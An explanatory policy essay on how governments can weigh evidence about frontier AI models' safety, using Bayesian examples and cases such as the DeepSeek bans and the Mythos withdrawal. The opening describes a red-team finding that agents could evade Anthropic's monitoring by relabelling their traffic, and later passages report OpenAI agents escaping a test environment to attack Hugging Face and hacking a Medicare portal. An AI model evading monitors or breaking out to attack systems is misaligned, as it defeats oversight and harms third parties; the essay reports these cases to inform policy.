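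In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the company's system for monitoring its own AI agents. The system monitored only traffic that Anthropic's software had labelled as coming from Claude Code, the company's programming tool. An agent could avoid the monitors by changing a single setting so that its traffic was labelled as something else. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems.

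The high catch rate behind Anthropic's low risk rating for Opus 5.5 covers only monitored activity. An embedded assessor can check how much activity goes unmonitored by comparing the written policy with the working system and asking the engineers about any differences.

The second attempt was more limited. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. They could not query the model involved or directly examine data from the relevant systems. They had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. They had planned two days on site, but OpenAI agreed to extra visits so they could clear up questions and fill gaps in earlier drafts.

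In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI committed to hosting embedded assessors, in Anthropic's case on an ongoing basis. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, with a detailed public report at least every three months. The developer would have a narrow right to remove sensitive information, but the assessors would keep editorial control and state whether anything removed was material to their conclusions. A ministry abroad would then at least know when important evidence was missing from a report.

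Embedded assessors could still miss things. Employees may speak less freely around them or move sensitive conversations elsewhere, and assessors who depend on good relations with a company may not press every concern. Brundage and colleagues think it is not yet feasible to reach the highest level of assurance, at which an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company.

These assessors would also mostly examine how developers use AI internally. That is relevant to a country that an escaped agent might attack, as Australia found with Medicare. But the proposal doesn't require them to test refusals in Swahili, or the version of a model that a local company sells to clinics in Nairobi. Kenya's health ministry would have to run those tests itself, and it could start with a customer account and Swahili speakers.

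## Which national decisions the evidence can support

Kenya's health ministry might read a model's system card, run its own tests and find nothing wrong. Before buying the model, the ministry should ask how likely it would be to find nothing wrong with a model it ought to reject.

### How far a reassuring report should move a reader

Most system cards are reassuring overall, because developers rarely release a model they have judged unsafe. A reassuring card is therefore strong evidence of safety only if the developer would probably have published a different card for an unsafe model.

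An illustrative example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose the ministry starts with a 20 per cent chance that a model is unacceptable for its clinics. If the model is acceptable, the developer publishes a reassuring card with probability 0.95. If it is unacceptable, the probability is still 0.60, because the tests may miss the problem or staff may interpret unclear results generously. After reading a reassuring card, the ministry should put the chance that the model is unacceptable at:

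(0.20 × 0.60) / (0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.95) = 0.12 / 0.88 ≈ 14%

So the card has lowered the chance by only about six percentage points. Now suppose a government institute runs its own tests and also publishes a reassuring report. The probability of such a report is 0.90 if the model is acceptable and 0.20 if it is not:

(0.136 × 0.20) / (0.136 × 0.20 + 0.864 × 0.90) ≈ 3%

The institute's report reduces the risk much more because the institute would catch four in five unacceptable models, while the developer would catch only two in five.

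This second step assumes that the institute's mistakes are unrelated to the developer's. If the institute reused the developer's tests, an unacceptable model that had passed them once would probably pass them again. Suppose that, after a reassuring card, the institute's report is reassuring with probability 0.95 for an acceptable model and 0.70 for an unacceptable one. A reassuring report then lowers the chance that the model is unacceptable only to about 10 per cent. If the institute merely repeated the card's findings, the chance would stay at 14 per cent.

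Nobody knows the real probabilities for any developer, but officials can ask of each reassuring sentence whether they would probably have read it even if the model were dangerous.

### When silence is bad news

Sometimes there is no system card, or the card leaves out a risk. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published an influential argument for treating a firm's silence as bad news. As *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) explains, the firm with the best news will publish it, so readers conclude that the silent firms have something worse. The firm with the second-best news then has a reason to publish too, and so on.

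Suppose five developers have safety scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which they can prove, and a government assumes that each silent developer has the average score of the silent group. If nobody publishes, the government assumes every developer has a 3, so the developers with a 4 and a 5 publish. The average of the remaining three is 2, so the developer with a 3 publishes, and then the developer with a 2 does too. Only the developer with the lowest score stays silent, and the government can work out its score.

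This no longer holds if publishing has a downside for developers. Suppose publishing takes staff time or reveals trade secrets, and a developer considers that as bad as losing 1.2 points. The developers with 4 and 5 still publish. The developer with a 3 would be left with 1.8 if it published, so it prefers to stay silent and be treated as a 2. The government then cannot distinguish it from the worst developer.

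The argument also fails if readers can't verify what a company publishes, because the worst developer could simply claim a 5. Outsiders can check few claims about a company's internal monitoring, so they can learn little from a reassuring statement about it or from the lack of one.

Developers must also have the information themselves. Officials in Canberra could not have distinguished the weeks before OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach from the weeks when it knew and chose to wait.

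Companies may also stay silent because they don't know what their audience wants, as CLS Blue Sky Blog discusses. A high hacking score, for example, might attract a security firm but alarm a regulator.

People tend to trust silence too much even when the argument does apply. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News*, had participants play a game in which one player could reveal or withhold private information from another. Players revealed good news and withheld bad news, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. A ministry gets little such feedback, since it may never find out what a system card left out.

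A ministry can learn more from a developer's silence if it asks a precise question, such as whether the developer has tested refusals in Swahili. Answering yes or no takes almost no effort and reveals no secrets, so if the developer doesn't answer, the ministry has good reason to assume the answer is no.

### Admissions and publicity

In the invented example, the developer publishes an alarming card for 40 per cent of unacceptable models and 5 per cent of acceptable ones. An alarming card therefore raises the chance that the model is unacceptable from 20 per cent to 67 per cent:

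(0.20 × 0.40) / (0.20 × 0.40 + 0.80 × 0.05) = 0.08 / 0.12 ≈ 67%

This is a far bigger change than the reassuring card produced. A company normally has little to gain from frightening its customers, so a report that hurts its own interests is more likely to be true.

Some critics think AI companies have something to gain from announcing that their models are dangerous. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that some of these announcements are "Fear, Uncertainty and Doubt", and connect them with the companies' need to raise enormous sums for training. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, some people saw the release of Claude Mythos Preview as a publicity stunt. RUSI adds that hype and genuine concern have long existed side by side in these companies.

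If developers published alarming cards for 20 per cent of acceptable models instead of 5 per cent, such a card would be a much weaker reason to worry, because it would raise the chance that the model is unacceptable only to 33 per cent.

The objection is strongest when an alarming claim also advertises the model, as when a company says its model is too good at hacking to release. OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor has less obvious advertising value. RUSI also notes that developers admit many of their tests are only proxies, with results that are sensitive to noise. This admission deserves to be taken seriously because it makes the developers' own reassuring results less convincing.

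### What a mistake would cost

A 14 per cent chance that a model is unacceptable may be enough to justify a warning but not a ban. Let p be that chance, C the cost of acting against a model that turns out to be acceptable, and L the loss from failing to act against one that is not. A government should act if:

p × L > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (C + L)

The amounts in this table are also invented.

| Decision | C | L | Act if p is above |
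|---|---|---|---|
| Warn hospitals | $100,000 | $10 million | 1% |
| Refuse to buy | $1 million | $15 million | 6% |
| Withdraw a model that clinics depend on | $20 million | $30 million | 40% |

With these numbers, the government should warn hospitals even if two reassuring reports lower p to 3 per cent. It should buy the model only if the institute's report is independent, because p is still about 10 per cent if the institute reused the developer's tests. An alarming system card would justify withdrawing the model if such cards are rare for acceptable models, but not if developers often publish them for publicity.

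The next table applies the same reasoning to the six deployment decisions.

| Decision | Evidence needed | Is it public? | If acting is a mistake | If not acting is a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General warning | A credible sign that a risk has changed | Usually | Wasted work, and less attention to the next warning | Organisations leave known weaknesses open |
| Sector guidance | How the sector uses the product and where its data go | Partly | Staff avoid a useful tool | Staff expose patients or confidential data |
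| Government purchase | The version and safeguards on offer, and results on local tasks | Partly; trials and a contract can add a lot | The state pays for a poor or unsafe product | Public services miss out on a useful one |
| Conditions on sale | A specific fault and a way to check the repair | Often for privacy, rarely for dangerous abilities | The company may leave the market | The fault remains |
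| Restriction | A risk that is worse for certain users or tasks | Often for data security, rarely for dangerous abilities | Those users lose a useful tool | Secrets leak or users come to harm |
| Withdrawal | Strong evidence of serious harm, and reason to think withdrawal would stop it | Rarely | Services that depend on the model fail | The harm continues |

### Warnings and sector guidance

Governments could issue their April 2026 advisories on Claude Mythos Preview with little evidence because most of the advice was useful anyway. They need to be more careful when a warning comes from a state with a commercial interest.

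In April 2026 the US State Department sent a cable ordering a global warning about DeepSeek and other Chinese developers, which it accused of distillation, or training a model on the outputs of another developer's model. According to Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek*, the cable was also meant to prepare for "potential follow-up and outreach by the US government". DeepSeek had previously denied intentionally using data generated by OpenAI's models.

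American developers compete with these companies for foreign customers. The accusation may still be true, but a ministry that has heard only the American side should look for evidence it can check. It can run DeepSeek's open-weight models itself to see how well their safeguards work, though this would not settle how DeepSeek trained them.

Australia has offered sector guidance on DeepSeek. Its Department of Home Affairs warned infrastructure companies about the risks after banning DeepSeek from federal government systems, according to *Home Affairs warns infrastructure companies on DeepSeek dangers*, an article republished by Senator Paterson. Alastair MacGibbon of the security company CyberCX wanted the government to extend the ban to these companies and to business more widely, and said industry leaders wanted direction.

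The request is reasonable because an electricity company can't read the government's intelligence. But a company that uses a chatbot to draft advertisements faces a different risk from one that gives it network diagrams. Guidance explaining which data staff should never enter would help both companies without requiring more evidence about the model.

### Government purchase

Purchasing rules often focus on where data go and who controls the service. Australia's GovAI platform, which serves government agencies, runs on cloud services from Amazon and Microsoft. Government accreditation of such services adds requirements for data security and staff clearances (Merchant, 2026, *Sovereignty through managed dependence*). A buyer can inspect these safeguards. They help protect confidential documents, but they don't show whether a model gives good answers or refuses dangerous requests.

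The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025) warned government agencies against adopting models carelessly and urged lower levels of government to use the same systems as higher ones. But the guidelines did not recommend particular models or explain how to select one. Lower levels that share a system do not each have to run their own evaluation, but a mistake by the higher level then affects all of them.

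A buyer can use a contract to make up for some missing evidence. Memorandum 11, a White House policy, requires terms that prevent a company from disabling an AI system or substantially changing it without the federal government's knowledge and approval, according to a Fudan University account. Few countries have enough bargaining power to demand a veto over such changes. A smaller buyer could more realistically ask for notice when the safeguards change, and for the right to end the contract if its own tests then show a problem.

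### Conditions on sale

Data protection authorities provide the best examples of conditions that worked. In March 2023 Italy's authority, the Garante, temporarily banned ChatGPT because of problems such as poor information for users and weak age checks. The ban ended within weeks, after OpenAI improved its privacy notices and let users opt out of having their data used for training (Christakis and Raj, 2026, *DeepSeek One Year Later*).

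South Korea had a similar experience with DeepSeek in 2025. Its privacy regulator negotiated changes, and the service resumed within ten weeks. Christakis and Raj think DeepSeek cooperated partly because the regulator had a record of strict enforcement.

Each regulator could point to a specific fault, and much of the evidence was public. Anyone could read the companies' privacy policies or see whether an app asked for a user's age. A regulator that required a company to stop its model from helping with biological weapons would find compliance much harder to check.

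### The restrictions on DeepSeek

On 4 February 2025, Australia ordered federal bodies to remove DeepSeek's products. The head of Home Affairs cited "threat and risk analysis", the company's extensive data collection, and the risk that a foreign government could demand the data in ways that conflict with Australian law, according to Information Age's *DeepSeek ban extended to federal govt devices*. The order did not cover government-owned companies such as Australia Post. On 21 February, the department published a similar order on the Russian security company Kaspersky, according to the department's *Protective security directions under PSPF*.

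The Czech Republic published much more of its reasoning. The country's cyber security agency issued NÚKIB's *Warning Regarding Certain Products of the Company DeepSeek* (2025) on 9 July 2025 and rated the threat as high. It cited several kinds of evidence:

- Chinese law requires companies to help the state's intelligence services.
- DeepSeek stores users' data in China.
- The iPhone app sent some data without encryption, and researchers had found an unsecured database with more than a million lines of logs, including users' chats.
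- A group linked to Chinese intelligence had attacked the Czech foreign ministry's network since 2022.

The Czech government banned DeepSeek in the state administration because of this warning, the prime minister said (Associated Press, *The Czech Republic bans DeepSeek in state administration over cybersecurity concerns*, 2025).

NÚKIB used classified information from partners as well as its own analysis, but outsiders can check important parts of its case by reading the laws and examining the app. The agency could reach its conclusion without knowing whether DeepSeek's models could help someone build a weapon.

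The agency also matched the restriction to the evidence. It exempted DeepSeek's open models if an organisation runs them locally with no connection to the company's servers. Running them this way avoids most of the danger NÚKIB described, which came from sending data to China, although the agency's concern about censored answers could still apply.

NÚKIB relied on one weaker argument. It listed measures by ten countries and territories, counting several US states as one, and argued that such a varied group must have identified the risk objectively. But governments often copy one another. The Montana Department of Justice (2025) cited bans in Australia, South Korea, Taiwan and Italy to support its own. The South Australian Government's *SACSF Ruling 4* (2025) gives the same reason as the Australian federal government, in the same words.

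These governments may all be right, and South Australia had good reason to adopt a federal decision instead of repeating the analysis. But another country should count the separate investigations behind the bans, because ten bans based on two analyses provide only two pieces of evidence. NÚKIB's examination of the app is stronger evidence than its list.

A mistaken device ban would probably have done little harm, since officials could use another chatbot. When the US Congress restricted DeepSeek on intelligence systems, it allowed exceptions for national security and research, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*.

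### Withdrawal

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked DeepSeek about its data practices on 28 January 2025. The company replied the next day that it did not operate in Italy, had removed its app from Italian app stores and was not subject to EU data protection law. The Garante found that Italians could still use the website, and on 30 January it prohibited DeepSeek from processing their data. Christakis and Raj report that the ban was still in force a year later.

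The Garante could act quickly because it had a law to enforce, could see for itself that the website worked, and did not need to prove that the model was dangerous.

Christakis and Raj think regulation has kept DeepSeek's market share low in Western countries. Worldwide, though, downloads of its products rose by 960 per cent in the nine months after it released the R1 model. A country may be able to protect its own residents by withdrawing a service, but it should not expect to change how a company behaves elsewhere.

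The US order against Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026 shows the harm a withdrawal can do. RUSI reports that the order followed a disagreement over a jailbreak that an adversary might exploit. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey write in *Access is Not Safety* that the stated reason "proved overstated". The government soon lifted the order, but according to Woodward and Rogoyski, the customers in allied countries who had lost the models had no contractual remedy.

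Access to these models does not prevent a hasty decision, since the United States made one with better access than any other government. Countries with less evidence could limit the damage from such a decision by suspending a model for a fixed period, exempting essential services and stating in advance what evidence would end the suspension. If people were already being seriously hurt, a government would have a stronger case for suspending the model first and arranging exemptions afterwards.

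### Access, bargaining and resilience

Researchers disagree about how countries that depend on foreign models should improve their position. Merchant argues that Australia can't realistically build frontier models, so it should negotiate with the US government and American companies for access to the same models that Americans can use, and for reliable computing power within Australia. In return, it could offer critical minerals, sites for data centres and testing skills.

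Merchant wants Australia's AI safety institute to focus on national security tests informed by intelligence about adversaries. She argues that a broader institute would duplicate work the United States can get elsewhere. The narrower focus is a sensible way to gain influence in Washington, but it would do little to help an Australian hospital learn how a chatbot treats its patients.

RUSI is more concerned about who decides on access, what published criteria they use, and what a country can do if it is refused. It also says developers are reluctant to give the EU's AI Office access because it is a regulator. A country that wants to test models itself may therefore get more access if its testing body has no power to punish anyone, but that body will have to persuade another authority to act on what it finds.

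In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht treats frontier AI more like an imported commodity. He worries that suppliers could raise prices, reduce supply when computing power is scarce, or cut a country off completely. Countries can't stockpile AI as they can oil. He recommends national agreements with several suppliers, software that works with different models, and a less advanced model from a close ally as a fallback.

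A country negotiating such an agreement for its whole economy would be in a much better position than a single ministry to ask for parts of the Model Report, or for test results in its own languages. The agreement would not by itself show whether the imported model was safe.

Leicht argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that countries outside the United States and China have little hope of influencing how companies develop frontier models, and that they should invest in protecting themselves from misuse and economic harm. He also doubts that the EU's transparency rules achieve enough beyond California's SB 53 to have been worth the effort.

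His argument has some merit for a country such as Kenya, which never sees the full Model Report. The EU gains more from its rules than such countries do.

Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey object that access to a model gives a country no control over how companies train it or how fast they develop the next one. They point to the OpenAI models that broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. A country with excellent access to those models could still have had no say in how OpenAI contained them.

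They propose that medium-sized economies pool their money, energy, researchers and chips to build frontier models together. They acknowledge that Europe has about a tenth of the United States' operating AI computing power, and that nobody has yet demonstrated the newest methods for training across several sites at the scale of the largest models.

Merchant cites an estimate that frontier development costs about $500 billion, and notes that the national champions in France and Canada, Mistral and Cohere, are falling further behind. Leicht adds that a government with an expensive national project may put off import deals because it still hopes the project will succeed. These are strong objections to relying on a partnership to provide frontier models soon, but weaker objections to sharing staff and tests, which would cost far less.

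Woodward and Rogoyski recommend combining access guarantees, open-weight models as a backup, shared regional capacity and better basic security. A large country may be able to afford all four. A small one should probably start with security and contracts, because both are useful whichever model it buys and whether or not the supplier's claims are true. Tests in local languages should come next, since nobody else is likely to do them.

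Australia's response to the Medicare breach included several such measures. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese conveyed the country's "extreme concern" to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Cyprus Mail. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the government also set up a taskforce to review how it handles AI incidents and began a forensic investigation. Because the statistics portal was an old system, the minister for government services asked for its data to be moved to a better-protected platform, which her department could do without access to OpenAI's model.
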